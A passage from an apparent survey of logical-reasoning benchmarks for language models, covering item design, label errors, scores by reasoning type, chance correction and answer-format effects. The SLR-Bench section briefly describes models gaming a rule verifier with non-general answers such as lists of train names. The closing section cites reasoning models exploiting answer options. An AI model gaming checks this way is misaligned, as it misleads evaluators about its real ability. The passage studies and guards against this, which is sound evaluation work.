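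The problem returns when developers train on generated puzzles, as many now do. A score on new puzzles from the same program would then be as doubtful as BERT's. But training on easy items doesn't always fail. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) reports that a model trained only on chains of at most four steps also solved chains of up to eleven. In its theory, this result requires enough simple examples in the training mix.

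### The same logic in different words

ProofWriter and LogiQA differ in logic, wording, length and subject, so a better test keeps the logic fixed. *Disentangling Logic* (Hua, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) does this with a dataset called ContextHub. A program generates a logical template of up to five levels, and one version of the item states it with bare variables, such as "(A or B) → C". For the other versions, a language model replaces the variables with sentences on a topic such as health, religion or mathematics. Another model and five human annotators then check these versions. All versions of an item have the same answer, which is True, False or undetermined.

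The table gives scores on deductive items as average F1, a measure that treats the three answers equally. The "worded" columns are averages over nine topics.

| Difficulty level | GPT-4o, abstract | GPT-4o, worded | Llama 3.1 8B, abstract | Llama 3.1 8B, worded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 82 | 78 | 85 |
| 2 | 99 | 68 | 52 | 70 |
| 3 | 92 | 54 | 51 | 56 |
| 4 | 84 | 46 | 45 | 49 |

GPT-4o scored far higher on the abstract items than on the worded ones, and the gap grew to 38 points at the hardest level. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, scored higher on the worded items, and at level 4 it slightly outscored GPT-4o on them. Among models of that generation, then, the same change of wording could make an item harder for one model and easier for another.

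Hua and colleagues conclude that stronger models do better on abstract logic and weaker ones rely on context. Their results fit this only loosely. The largest Llama model behaved like GPT-4o, but Alibaba's 110-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 did about equally well on the abstract and worded versions at levels 2 and 4. The finding also conflicts with earlier work, including Saparov and He's, which found that GPT-3 models made fewer mistakes when the context matched the real world. One explanation is that wording can help a model that guesses from common sense but hinder one that tries to follow the logic, because that model must first extract the logic from the words.

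A language model wrote the worded items to fit a template, so they read a little unnaturally, and clumsy writing may account for some of the gap. Annotators checked a sample and found that 96.4% of the level 4 items and all of the easier ones followed their template. Errors at that rate can't explain a 38-point difference.

Hua and colleagues also fine-tuned four models on 1,280 items of each kind. Models trained on abstract items did well on other abstract items but poorly on worded ones, especially at the harder levels. Models trained on worded items handled both. Training on a single topic often worked as well as training on a mixture, so variety of topic does not seem to explain the difference.

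### Answering without the premises

Human-written items can also be easier than they look, because a model may have learned the answer in training. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *JustLogic* by asking GPT-4 the questions without their premises. If the premises are necessary, the score should be close to chance.

| Dataset | Origin | GPT-4 without premises | Guessing | Difference |
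|---|---|---|---|---|
| JustLogic | synthetic | 33.7% | 33.3% | 0.4 |
| CLUTRR | synthetic | 8.3% | 6.3% | 2.0 |
| ProofWriter | synthetic | 37.0% | 33.3% | 3.7 |
| FOLIO | human-written | 40.0% | 33.3% | 6.7 |
| LogiQA 2.0 | human-written | 52.1% | 25.0% | 27.1 |

GPT-4 got more than half of the LogiQA 2.0 questions right without reading the passage. Chen and colleagues attribute this to prior knowledge, but it could also be due to clues in the answer options, or to contamination, because LogiQA has been public since 2020. The options alone probably don't explain GPT-4's score, since RoBERTa, trained on the original LogiQA, scored only 28.9% without the passages.

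JustLogic was designed to use natural sentences without letting models answer from prior knowledge. A program builds a proof from seven basic forms of argument and then fills it with unrelated sentences from a database of about a million general statements. In one item, the premises are that either relics are artifacts or dogs can bark, that if relics are artifacts then fertilizers contain phosphorus, and that if dogs can bark then fertilizers contain phosphorus. It follows that fertilizers contain phosphorus. That conclusion is true in the real world, but other items have false conclusions, so knowing the facts doesn't help.

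JustLogic's synthetic items are not especially easy. GPT-4o scored 65.6% on JustLogic, 64.5% on LogiQA 2.0 and 76.3% on FOLIO, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 80.9%, 87.6% and 86.2% respectively. The generator can also make items with longer proofs. On items with 8 to 11 arguments, GPT-4o's score fell to 53.0% and DeepSeek-R1's to 65.0%. GPT-5.5, released in 2026, scored 88.8% on the standard test set. Eighteen people who answered seven questions each averaged 73.0%.

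Difficulty also depended on the form of argument. Accuracy was about 10 points lower on average for proofs that contained *reductio ad absurdum* (assuming a statement and deriving a contradiction from it) than for other proofs of the same size. Lengthening the text with irrelevant sentences had almost no effect, and neither did adding the connective "and".

JustLogic has statistical features of its own. When the answer is True or False, the statement in the question always appears in the paragraph, either directly or negated. When the answer is Uncertain, the program takes the statement from elsewhere, so it doesn't appear. Chen and colleagues wrote a simple rule that answers Uncertain if the statement is missing from the paragraph and otherwise looks for negative phrasing in the question. With access to the program's list of statements, this rule scored 79.6%, better than seven of the ten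 models they tested. Using only the text, it scored 71.8%.

The weaker models probably benefited from this by accident. A model that can't find a proof tends to answer Uncertain, and GPT-4o mini gave that answer to 67.7% of the items, though it was correct for only 34.9%. On the items that the rule gets wrong, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy drops from 80.9% to 66.2%, while GPT-5.5's drops only from 88.8% to 83.2%. The human participants did slightly better on those items than on the rest. So a synthetic dataset can get the best score of the five on the no-premises test and still give away many of its answers.

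### Scores on older benchmarks in 2026

By 2026, the best models had made most of these comparisons out of date. *HyperLogic* reports results on seven older benchmarks for three models from the summer of 2026: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each model answered the same 200 items per benchmark at its highest reasoning setting, and missing or unreadable answers counted as wrong.

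| Benchmark | Kind of item | GPT-5.6 Sol | GLM-5.3 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthQuest | puzzles about who is lying | 100% | 99.5% | 100% |
| ZebraLogic | grid puzzles from a program | 100% | 99.5% | 98.5% |
| SATBench | stories written around SAT formulas | 97.5% | 97.0% | 98.0% |
| FOLIO | stories by human writers | 85.0% | 86.0% | 84.5% |
| LogicBench | scenarios built around inference rules | 87.0% | 81.0% | 77.5% |
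| DivLogicEval | deliberately counterintuitive statements | 80.5% | 77.5% | 79.5% |
| Multi-LogiEval | scenarios that combine several inference rules | 81.0% | 79.5% | 69.0% |

Models now solve nearly all the puzzles in the three generated sets. In 2024, Llama-3.1-405B solved only 32.6% of the puzzles in one of them, ZebraLogic. But synthetic items aren't always easy. The items in LogicBench and Multi-LogiEval also start from formal inference rules, yet two of the three models did worse on LogicBench than on FOLIO, and all three did worse on Multi-LogiEval than on FOLIO.

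Ambiguity in the text is a more likely explanation for differences in difficulty than whether the items are synthetic. A grid puzzle lists its constraints, so any careful reader reaches the same solution. A scenario about everyday life leaves more room to disagree about what a sentence implies, whether a person or a program chose the underlying logic. The table can't confirm this explanation because the benchmarks differ in many other ways.

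With only 200 items per benchmark, small differences mean little. The 95% margin of error for a score p on n items is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a score of 85% on 200 items, this gives a margin of about 5 points either way, so a model's true accuracy on FOLIO could plausibly be from 80% to 90%. For 98%, the margin is about 2 points. The formula doesn't work at 100%, but a model that gets all 200 items right could have an error rate of up to about 1.5%. The three models' FOLIO scores differ by only three items, so they are effectively tied. The gap of 11 to 13.5 points between SATBench and FOLIO is too large to be due to chance, and so is the 12-point spread on Multi-LogiEval.

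### How much of FOLIO's gap is the answer key?

The models lost about 15 points on FOLIO, and faulty labels may explain around half of that. Brunello and colleagues found that 8.4% of the labels in FOLIO's validation split are wrong, and they point out that FOLIO's curators split the data at random, so the other splits may well contain errors too. If a model answers every mislabeled item correctly, all of those answers count as wrong under the original key. A model that scores 85% overall would then have matched the key on about 93% of the correctly labeled items (0.85/0.916).

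This estimate is rough. With 17 errors in 202 labels, the true error rate could be from about 5% to 12%, which would put the corrected score between 89% and 97%. A model may also share some of the annotators' mistakes, in which case it gained points from the faulty key and the correction should be smaller. If a model misses 7% of FOLIO's sound items, some of those may be hard, and others may contain ambiguous wording, such as "either … or", that the model read differently from the annotators.

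### Synthetic items that are still hard

Some reasoning models can still fail on generated items, even when the problem is simple. Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, used SAT formulas with only two alternatives per clause, which a computer can solve quickly at any size. Each clause amounts to a pair of "if … then" statements. For example, "Ana is on the blue team or Ben is on the red team" means that if Ana isn't on the blue team, Ben is on the red team, and if Ben isn't on the red team, Ana is on the blue team. The formula is contradictory if a chain of such statements leads from some claim to its opposite and back.

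One test used only contradictory formulas, which the models had to recognize as unsatisfiable. When the number of clauses rose from 5 to 100, accuracy fell from 100% to 76.7% for Qwen3-Next and from 91.7% to 40.0% for GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model. Two of Microsoft's Phi reasoning models fell from 83.3% and 95.0% to zero. Random guessing would have scored about 50%, so the Phi models must have been calling the formulas satisfiable whenever they failed to find the contradiction. The same tendency makes satisfiable formulas look easy. All seven models correctly labeled every formula in a set of satisfiable formulas with 10 clauses, but when they had to produce an assignment that worked, their success rates ranged from 1.7% to 93.3%.

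## Does the type of reasoning decide how hard an item is?

Three benchmarks that report scores by type of reasoning disagree about which type is hardest. In 2023, Luo and colleagues found that large models did best at abduction, then deduction, then induction on LogiGLUE's left-out datasets. In 2025, Sheng and colleagues found nearly the reverse on the UniADILR dataset, where GPT-4 did best at induction and failed most of the abductive items. Liu and colleagues found that six of seven reasoning models did worst at deduction on LogiEval's exam questions.

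| Type | LogiGLUE, GPT-4 | UniADILR, GPT-4 | LogiEval, average of seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | 73.6% | 55.1% | 75.9% |
| Abduction | 98.8% | 11.9% | 83.7% |
| Induction | 31.6% | 73.9% | 82.0% |
| Analogy | – | – | 87.1% |

GPT-4 solved 99% of the abductive items in one benchmark and 12% in another, so the label "abductive" is a poor predictor of how hard an item will be. Difficulty rankings differ between benchmarks mainly because the curators gave the same labels to quite different tasks.

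### LogiGLUE's ranking

LogiGLUE's abductive score comes only from the section of AbductionRules about people. A program wrote the rules, and the model must explain an observation. GPT-4 scored 98.8%, GPT-3.5 68.2% and the smallest Llama 2 model 52.5%. Luo and colleagues suggest that large models are good at finding likely causes because they have trained on so much text. That explanation would fit everyday stories, such as those in αNLI, better than rules written by a program. But αNLI is in LogiGLUE's training half, and the large models were tested only on the held-out half.

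Some of the printed averages are also wrong. GPT-4's eight deductive scores average 75.1%, not 73.6%, and its three inductive scores average 27.5%, not 31.6%. Llama 2's deductive scores average 51.3%, not 48.1%. The corrections don't change the order of the three types, but they put Llama 2's abductive average only 1.2 points above its deductive average, down from 4.4.

The inductive average is the least reliable of the three. GPT-4 scored 9.0% on CLUTRR's kinship puzzles, 1.3% on the inductive part of bAbi and 72.3% on the BIG-bench task about logical arguments. The BIG-bench task has only 32 items, and no whole number of correct answers out of 32 gives 72.3%. Without this task, GPT-4's inductive average falls to about 5%, roughly the accuracy expected from guessing on CLUTRR.

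A score that low suggests a problem other than difficulty. Luo and colleagues noticed that GPT-3.5 often replied that it could not determine the answer. They had told the models to use only the context, which does not settle the answer to a truly inductive item. Suppose the context is that Sam and Polly are green vumpuses and Rex is a vumpus, and the question is what color Rex is. The expected answer would be "green", but a model relying only on the context could reasonably reply that it can't tell. This might be why Llama 2, a much weaker model, scored 30.8% on the bAbi items that GPT-4 almost always failed.

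The scoring may also have contributed. Llama 2 scored 8.6% on CLUTRR in the main comparison but between 31% and 39% in the appendix, which covers the full set of items. Accepting synonyms improved Llama 2's results, so the lower figure may come from stricter matching of the answer text. If GPT-4's answers were matched just as strictly, its 9.0% is also too low.

GPT-4's deductive scores run from 52.5% to 97.4%, a range wider than the gap between its deductive and abductive averages. Its three lowest scores were on true-or-false datasets, including one that paraphrases ProofWriter's rules. Because LogiGLUE's prompt doesn't specify whether to assume an open or closed world, GPT-4 may have lost points there without making any mistake in logic.

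### Are kinship puzzles inductive?

CLUTRR's inductive label is doubtful because a model that already knows how family relations work only has to apply that knowledge, which is deduction. Most researchers nevertheless accept the label. Liu and colleagues write that CLUTRR "explicitly tests inductive reasoning", and Helff, Omar and colleagues (2025), in *SLR*, list it as inductive. Sheng and colleagues accept the label but criticize CLUTRR for covering only family relations, which language models already handle well.

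The type of reasoning an item tests depends on what the model has seen. LogiT5 had trained on 10,100 other CLUTRR stories, from which it probably learned some rules, and it solved all the held-out ones. GPT-4 had no such training, so it had to use what it already knew about families. Its low score on CLUTRR is therefore weak evidence of whether it can find a rule.

A curator can avoid the dispute by putting the particular cases in the item itself. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this with kinship. Its inductive items give several examples of a family relation, and the model must infer the rule they share. A stricter version would use invented words, so that the model could not have learned the rule anywhere else. If Ann is Bo's dax, Bo is Cy's wug and Ann is Cy's fep, and several other families follow the same pattern, the model should conclude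 that the dax of someone's wug is that person's fep.

### UniADILR: three types in one vocabulary

Sheng and colleagues built UniADILR so that its deduction, abduction and induction items would differ as little as possible apart from the type of reasoning. A program generates 3,200 items of each type from the formulas for that type. All three types use the same invented creatures and the same 417-word vocabulary, so neither common sense nor unfamiliar wording should favor one type over another.

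Each item gives a context and a statement, and the model has to pick out the sentences that support the statement. These made-up items follow the three formulas:

| Type | Statement | Sentences the model must pick |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Sam is a zumpus. | Every vumpus is a zumpus. Sam is a vumpus. |
| Abduction | Sam is a vumpus. | Every vumpus is a zumpus. Sam is a zumpus. |
| Induction | Every vumpus is a zumpus. | Sam is a vumpus. Sam is a zumpus. |

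The context also contains 10 to 20 distractors. The program makes them by changing either the individual or the property in a premise, but generally not both. "Sam is a vumpus" might become "Polly is a vumpus" or "Sam is bright". A model therefore can't find the right sentences just by looking for familiar words.

Sheng and colleagues tested five large models with zero, one, or three worked examples in the prompt. An answer counted as correct only if the model chose exactly the right sentences.

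| Model | Abduction | Deduction | Induction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.4% | 3.2% | 3.3% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.9% | 4.1% | 7.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.8% | 14.5% | 11.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.9% | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| GPT-4 | 11.9% | 55.1% | 73.9% |

Abduction was the hardest type for all five models. Sheng and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of abductive examples on the web, but the task itself may also explain it. "Every vumpus is a zumpus" and "Sam is a zumpus" do not prove that Sam is a vumpus, so a model that accepts only valid proofs will reject that conclusion. When Sheng and colleagues asked the models which type of reasoning they had used, the most common answer was deduction, especially from the GPT models.

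GPT-4's abductive score was even lower than the average score of a crude method that picks the sentences most similar to the statement. That method averaged 16.7% on these program-written items across all three reasoning types. GPT-4 seems to have selected the wrong kind of support rather than merely guessed.

The inductive items, though, are easier than the name suggests. The statement already gives the rule, so the model only has to find one individual with both of the properties that the rule mentions. Similarly, in the abductive items the model gets the explanation and has to give the evidence, whereas in AbductionRules it has to give the explanation. Salimi and colleagues complain that researchers use "abduction" for picking an explanation from a list, for judging a single explanation and for writing one from scratch, and UniADILR uses it for a fourth task.

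### Training on one type and testing on another

Sheng and colleagues also fine-tuned two versions of Google's T5, with 780 million and 3 billion parameters, on one type of reasoning at a time, then tested each copy on all three types. The last column shows results for copies trained on the two types other than the one tested.

| Model | Tested on | Trained on abduction | Trained on deduction | Trained on induction | Trained on the two other types |
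|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 780M | Abduction | 100% | 9.8% | 11.2% | 55.7% |
| T5 780M | Deduction | 32.3% | 100% | 48.8% | 60.8% |
| T5 780M | Induction | 10.7% | 40.8% | 100% | 70.0% |
| T5 3B | Abduction | 100% | 20.0% | 29.7% | 59.2% |
| T5 3B | Deduction | 66.9% | 99.7% | 55.0% | 53.3% |
| T5 3B | Induction | 28.6% | 66.6% | 100% | 69.3% |

For each type of reasoning, a copy of the model trained on that type solved nearly every item. So abduction in UniADILR is hard for a model that has not learned what counts as an abductive answer, but it is not hard in itself, even for a model far smaller than GPT-4.

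Skill at one type of reasoning transferred poorly and unevenly to the others. The larger T5 scored 66.9% on deduction after training on abduction, but only 20.0% on abduction after training on deduction. Sheng and colleagues conclude that training on two types instead of one improves accuracy on the remaining type by about 10 to 40 points. That holds for abduction in both models, but the larger T5 scored lower on deduction after training on both other types (53.3%) than after training on abduction alone (66.9%).

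Sheng and colleagues also print one average per type for the T5 models, next to the large models' scores. These match the averages of the columns above, so they group the results by the type the model trained on, not the type it was tested on. For T5 3B, they are 65.1% for abduction, 62.1% for deduction and 61.1% for induction, which makes abduction look like the easiest type. Averaging by the type tested, over the three copies that each trained on a single type, gives 49.9% for abduction, 73.9% for deduction and 65.1% for induction. The large models' scores can't have this problem, because changing the type of the worked examples moved their accuracy by no more than five points.

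### The same logic in realistic language

A second part of UniADILR has 500 items of each type in more realistic language. Experts wrote the first examples, GPT-3.5 produced more in the same style, and the experts corrected them. Another model then paraphrased the results, and the curators added 10 to 20 distracting sentences from Wikipedia. The average context grew from about 70 words to 274, and the vocabulary from 417 words to 9,652.

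The fine-tuned T5 models did much worse on the realistic items than on the simple ones, even when the type of reasoning matched their training. They had learned to handle sentences about vumpuses, and much of that skill did not carry over to the new wording. Llama 2 also did worse on the realistic items, but GPT-3.5 did better. Sheng and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 drew on common sense, and it may also have benefited from having drafted many of the items itself.

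### Is abduction harder when everything else is equal?

Like UniADILR, more recent comparisons find that abduction is harder than deduction when the two share the same material. *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT and Llama models generally did worse on abduction than on deduction in tasks based on syllogisms.

Zhu and colleagues generated four types of item from a single imaginary world. In one story, a red ball starts with Alice and ends up with Dave after a series of events. In a deductive item, the model has to work out the state of an object after the events. In an abductive item, it has to work out a missing event or starting fact. Inductive and analogical items use the family relations between the people.

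They trained a small 107-million-parameter model entirely on this world, so that they knew exactly what its training data contained. They then trained it further with reinforcement learning on 15 selections of stories that varied in length and in the amount of irrelevant activity. On kinds of story that a selection had left out, deduction, induction and analogy kept about 50% to 70% of their gains, while abduction got worse than it had been before the extra training. The training included 140,000 deductive tasks, 60,000 abductive ones and 10,000 each for the other two types. This imbalance doesn't explain abduction's decline, because induction and analogy improved with far fewer tasks.

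Zhu and colleagues found the same weakness at abduction in recent off-the-shelf models. They suggest that abduction is harder because the model has to reconstruct the states on both sides of a gap and infer what could have happened in between, while irrelevant events create many false matches. In a deductive item, the model only has to apply one event after another to the current state. This reason applies when a model has to search for the answer, but not when an exam question lists the possible explanations.

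### LogiEval: the kind of question matters more

In LogiEval, where every item is an exam question with answer options, abduction is no longer the hardest type. This table shows the scores by reasoning type, using labels that a language model proposed and annotators reviewed.

| Type | Items | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Grok 3 | o4-mini | Qwen3-235B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
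| Abduction | 961 | 81.1% | 77.3% | 86.9% | 84.5% | 87.7% | 86.0% | 82.7% |
| Analogy | 379 | 85.2% | 89.6% | 83.1% | 87.5% | 86.2% | 90.5% | 87.9% |
| Deduction | 3,681 | 77.4% | 78.2% | 77.6% | 73.7% | 74.7% | 72.6% | 77.2% |
| Induction | 1,214 | 79.2% | 81.5% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 84.1% | 78.6% | 80.7% |

Liu and colleagues also scored the same answers by kind of question:

| Kind of question | Items | Average of seven models | Lowest model | Highest model |
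|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essential part | 55 | 98.0% | 94.9% | 100% |
| Definition matching | 324 | 91.5% | 87.4% | 96.1% |
| Logical sequence | 135 | 90.2% | 83.5% | 95.2% |
| Argument analysis | 1,354 | 86.8% | 81.2% | 89.9% |
| Odd one out | 71 | 82.1% | 77.9% | 88.7% |
| Textual entailment | 3,402 | 79.3% | 75.2% | 83.8% |
| Artificial language | 195 | 75.4% | 54.5% | 91.7% |
| Situational judgment | 310 | 72.8% | 67.6% | 77.3% |
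| Blood relations | 91 | 69.1% | 58.2% | 74.9% |
| Syllogism | 308 | 64.5% | 51.9% | 73.5% |

Average scores differ by up to 11 points across the four types of reasoning and by up to 34 points across the ten kinds of question. Matching a case to a definition and drawing a conclusion from a syllogism are both deductive, since each applies general statements, but the models averaged 91.5% on the first task and 64.5% on the second. Textual entailment makes up more than half of LogiEval and probably supplies most of its deductive items, so the benchmark's deductive score may mostly reflect how well models do on that one kind of question.

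The models also have different weaknesses. Grok 3 had the highest score on artificial languages (91.7%) and the lowest on syllogisms (51.9%), while QwQ-32B showed the reverse, with 54.5% on artificial languages and 73.5% on syllogisms. Grok 3's syllogism score is well above the 20% expected from guessing on questions with five options, although Liu and colleagues describe it as near-random.

Small differences in these tables mean little because the numbers aren't fully consistent. Weighting DeepSeek-R1's four type scores by the number of items gives an overall score of 79.4%, but Liu and colleagues report 81.4%. DeepSeek-R1 is the only model that did worse on abduction than on deduction, and by just 0.8 points, so it may not be a real exception.

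The discrepancy for induction is bigger. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 84.0% on 1,214 inductive questions, which implies about 194 mistakes. But Liu and colleagues also report that it scored 36.0% on the 508 inductive questions in LogiEval-Hard, a subset of questions that a smaller model repeatedly got wrong. That implies about 325 mistakes, so the two scores can't come from the same set of answers. If the second score is right, Gemini's score on all the inductive questions can't be above 73.2%, and induction rather than deduction would be its weakest type. Only large gaps, such as the one between syllogisms and definition matching, are safe to rely on.

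### SLR-Bench: running the model's rule

None of these benchmarks clearly tests whether a model can find a general rule in a set of cases and state it. Such a test is hard to grade against a fixed answer key because many rules can fit the same cases. Helff and colleagues solve this in SLR-Bench by running the model's rule.

Each task describes some trains, their cars and the cars' properties, and states which trains are eastbound and which are westbound. The model has to write a rule that separates them, in the logic programming language Prolog. A program generates a task as follows:

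1. It writes a hidden rule, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". From level 6 on, a language model writes 30% of the rules for variety.
2. It generates a random train.
3. It applies the hidden rule to find out which way the train goes.
4. It keeps the train if the task still needs one going that way, and otherwise throws it away.
5. Once it has the same number of eastbound and westbound trains, it writes the question and a program that checks answers.

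Let B be the facts about the trains and H the model's rule. The rule passes if

B ∪ H ⊨ e for every eastbound train, and B ∪ H ⊭ e for every westbound train,

where e is the statement that the train is eastbound and ⊨ means "entails". In other words, the facts and the rule together must prove that every eastbound train is eastbound and must not prove it of any other train. A second score gives partial credit for the share of trains that the rule classifies correctly.

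In a made-up example, train 1 has a short red car and a long blue car, and train 2 has a long red car. Both are eastbound. Train 3 has a short blue car and train 4 has a long green car. Both are westbound.

| Proposed rule: a train is eastbound if it has … | Trains the rule sends east | Trains classified correctly | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a red car | 1, 2 | 4 of 4 | yes |
| a long car | 1, 2, 4 | 3 of 4 | no |
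| two cars | 1 | 3 of 4 | no |
| a long car and no green car | 1, 2 | 4 of 4 | yes |

The first and last rules both pass, although they would classify a train with one short red car differently. Accepting both is the right way to grade induction, since the four cases don't show which rule is correct. The task is to find the shortest rule that works, but the checking program also accepts longer ones.

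The benchmark has 20 levels, with 50 test tasks each. Higher levels have more trains, longer trains and longer rules.

| | Level 1 | Level 10 | Level 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains | 2 | 12 | 32 |
| Cars per train | 1 | 2–3 | 5–6 |
| Types of fact about a train | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Conditions in the hidden rule | 1 | 2–3 | 5 |

In the first five levels, the westbound trains differ from the eastbound ones only in the properties that matter to the rule. In a level 1 task from Helff and colleagues, the only relevant difference between the two trains is that one has a long car and the other a short one. From level 6 on, the trains also differ in many irrelevant ways, and the model has to work out which differences matter.

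Checking a rule only against the given cases can let through an answer that isn't a general rule, such as a list of the eastbound trains by name. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, therefore used a stricter check that also runs the rule on a copy of the task with the trains and cars renamed. These are the results for some of the models they tested:

| Model | Levels 1–5 | Levels 6–10 | Levels 11–15 | Levels 16–20 |
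|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 77% | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 100% | 100% | 74% | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 100% | 85% | 26% | 8% |
| GPT-4.5 | 96% | 61% | 6% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 31% | 2% | 1% |

GPT-5's accuracy varied by 50 points within a single type of reasoning, so induction can be trivial or very hard. Longer reasoning helped a lot. On the hardest levels, GPT-5 mini scored 8% at low effort and 44% at high effort, though at high effort it wrote about eleven times as much text over the whole benchmark.

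Much of the difficulty comes from the number of rules a solver might have to consider. *ReaComp* (2026) gives the number of candidate rules with up to four conditions, when there are L possible conditions to choose from, as

C(L, 1) + C(L, 2) + C(L, 3) + C(L, 4)

where C(L, k) is the number of ways to choose k of them. Twenty possible conditions give 6,195 candidate rules, and a hundred give about 4.1 million. *ReaComp* also tested programs that search through the candidates systematically, starting with the shortest. The language models did better on the easy levels, but the programs went on solving tasks at levels 16 to 20, where the language models collapsed.

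GPT-5 is now old, and newer models would probably score higher. *Openhagen Worlds* (2026) is a set of simulated discovery tasks that includes rule induction. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol solved 71 of the 84 tasks in its hardest tier, close to the 79 solved by the benchmark's reference "oracle".

SLR-Bench covers only induction in which each task has one hidden rule with no exceptions and every train is labeled correctly. Real cases usually have exceptions or labeling errors. A rule such as "most birds fly" would fail the benchmark's check because one counterexample, such as a penguin, is enough to reject it.

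Training on SLR-Bench also provides some indirect evidence that CLUTRR does not mainly test the ability to find rules in cases. After Helff and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the SLR-Bench train tasks, its score rose from 10.3% to 42.3% on a new set of rule-finding tasks about houses, but only from 25.5% to 32.1% on CLUTRR. If CLUTRR mainly tested rule-finding, the model's score on it should probably have risen more. However, the house tasks are also much closer in format to the train tasks, which may explain part of the difference.

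## Does the answer format change the score?

Random guessing averages 50% on true-or-false items but 25% on four-option items, so a model that scores 50% is doing better than guessing only in the four-option format. A list of options can also contain clues, and a model that recognizes a correct answer may be unable to write one. When an item has several correct answers, the score also depends on whether the benchmark gives partial credit for finding some of them.

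### Correcting for chance

The *chance level* of an item is the probability of getting it right by guessing at random, which is 1/k for an item with k options and one correct answer. The usual correction, the same one that rescaled LogiGLUE's fine-tuning scores, is

corrected accuracy = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

After correcting for guessing, 50% accuracy becomes a score of (0.5 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0 on two-option items and (0.5 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 0.33 on four-option items.

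*MuseBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand audiovisual art, applies the correction to each question separately because its questions have different numbers of options. *STEER-ME* (2025), a test of economic reasoning, gets the same result by giving one point for a correct answer and deducting 1/(k − 1) points for a wrong one, where k is the number of options. A model that gets 50 four-option questions right and 50 wrong earns 50 − 50/3 = 33.3 points.

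The formula assumes that a model either knows the answer or picks at random. If it knows a share s of the answers, its expected accuracy is s + (1 − s)/k, and solving for s gives the correction. Real models can also have partial knowledge. A model that could always rule out two of four options and then guessed would score 50% on average, or 33% after correction, without knowing any of the answers. Unbalanced labels also distort the corrected score. If 60% of the statements in a true-or-false dataset are true, a model that always answers "True" gets a corrected score of 20%, so the share of the most common label is a better baseline there.

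### Position bias

Some models prefer options in certain positions. If a model picks A whenever it is unsure, its score depends on how often A is the correct answer. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of how test conditions affect safety scores, cites earlier experiments in which reordering the options alone changed accuracy by 13% to 75%. In *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fitted a statistical model to the answers of 189 language models on 31,554 questions. The statistical model estimates each language model's position preference separately from its ability, and it predicted unseen answers better than methods that record only whether an answer is right.

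A simpler remedy is to ask each four-option question four times, rotating the options, and to give credit only if the model is right every time. This lowers the chance of getting credit by random guessing from 1/4 to 1/256 (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026, *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*).

Position bias seems to matter less for recent models on exam questions. Liu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *From 0-Order Selection to 2-Order Judgment*, shuffled the options of 6,235 exam questions, apparently the LogiEval set, and none of their twelve models' scores changed by more than 1.7 points. Shuffling the answer options of LSAT questions made no meaningful difference either.

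### Eliminating options

Exam writers invent wrong options for one question at a time, so a model can often find the right option by ruling out the others. Eltahir and colleagues use *answer pooling* to measure how much this helps. For example, they put all 20 options from five four-option questions about the same passage into one list and have the model match each question to a different option. The probability of guessing all five correctly falls from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1.9 million. A model that recognizes the right answers should be just as accurate with the pooled list, so Eltahir and colleagues call the accuracy a model loses its "elimination credit".

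The table shows results on QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages. The last column is the drop in score that remains after correcting both scores for chance (1/4 and 1/20).

| Model | Multiple choice | Pooled | Loss in points | Loss after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.5% | 92.3% | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.1% | 58.3% | 14.8 | 8.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.6% | 56.2% | 20.4 | 14.9 |
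| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.4% | 46.7% | 23.7 | 16.6 |

Correcting for chance removes only part of the loss, which would be expected if the weaker models were eliminating options rather than guessing blindly. Pooling also reverses the ranking of Gemma 3 12B and gpt-oss-120b. The longer prompt doesn't seem to cause the loss. When Eltahir and colleagues kept the prompt just as long but replaced the wrong options with correct answers from unrelated groups of questions, every model did at least as well as it had on multiple choice.

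All of these models had to answer with little or no reasoning, which probably made elimination look more important than it is for a reasoning model. Pooling also suits logic puzzles poorly because it requires each option to answer only one question, and several questions about the same seven committee members could share a correct answer.

Multiple choice also implies that one of the options is correct. When Eltahir and colleagues deleted some correct answers from the shared pool and allowed the model to answer "none", Qwen3-32B still chose an option for 99% of the questions whose correct answer was gone. That fell to 52% when each question had its own options, including "none of these". The wording of the "none" option also matters, at least for older models. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) reports that GPT-3.5 scored 16.7% on five-option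 math problems when the correct option was always "Something else", but 32.3% when it was "None of the above". The twelve models that Liu and colleagues tested in 2026 lost less than two points when "None of the above" replaced the correct option.

### Choosing an answer or producing one

*Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) tested 27 models on the same questions with and without answer options. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning. OpenAI's o3 must have gained less, since it already scored 77.3% without the options. Reasoning models gained more than others. They also beat guessing when they saw only the options and not the question, with Qwen3-32B doing so by 13 points.

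Raman and colleagues define the benefit as

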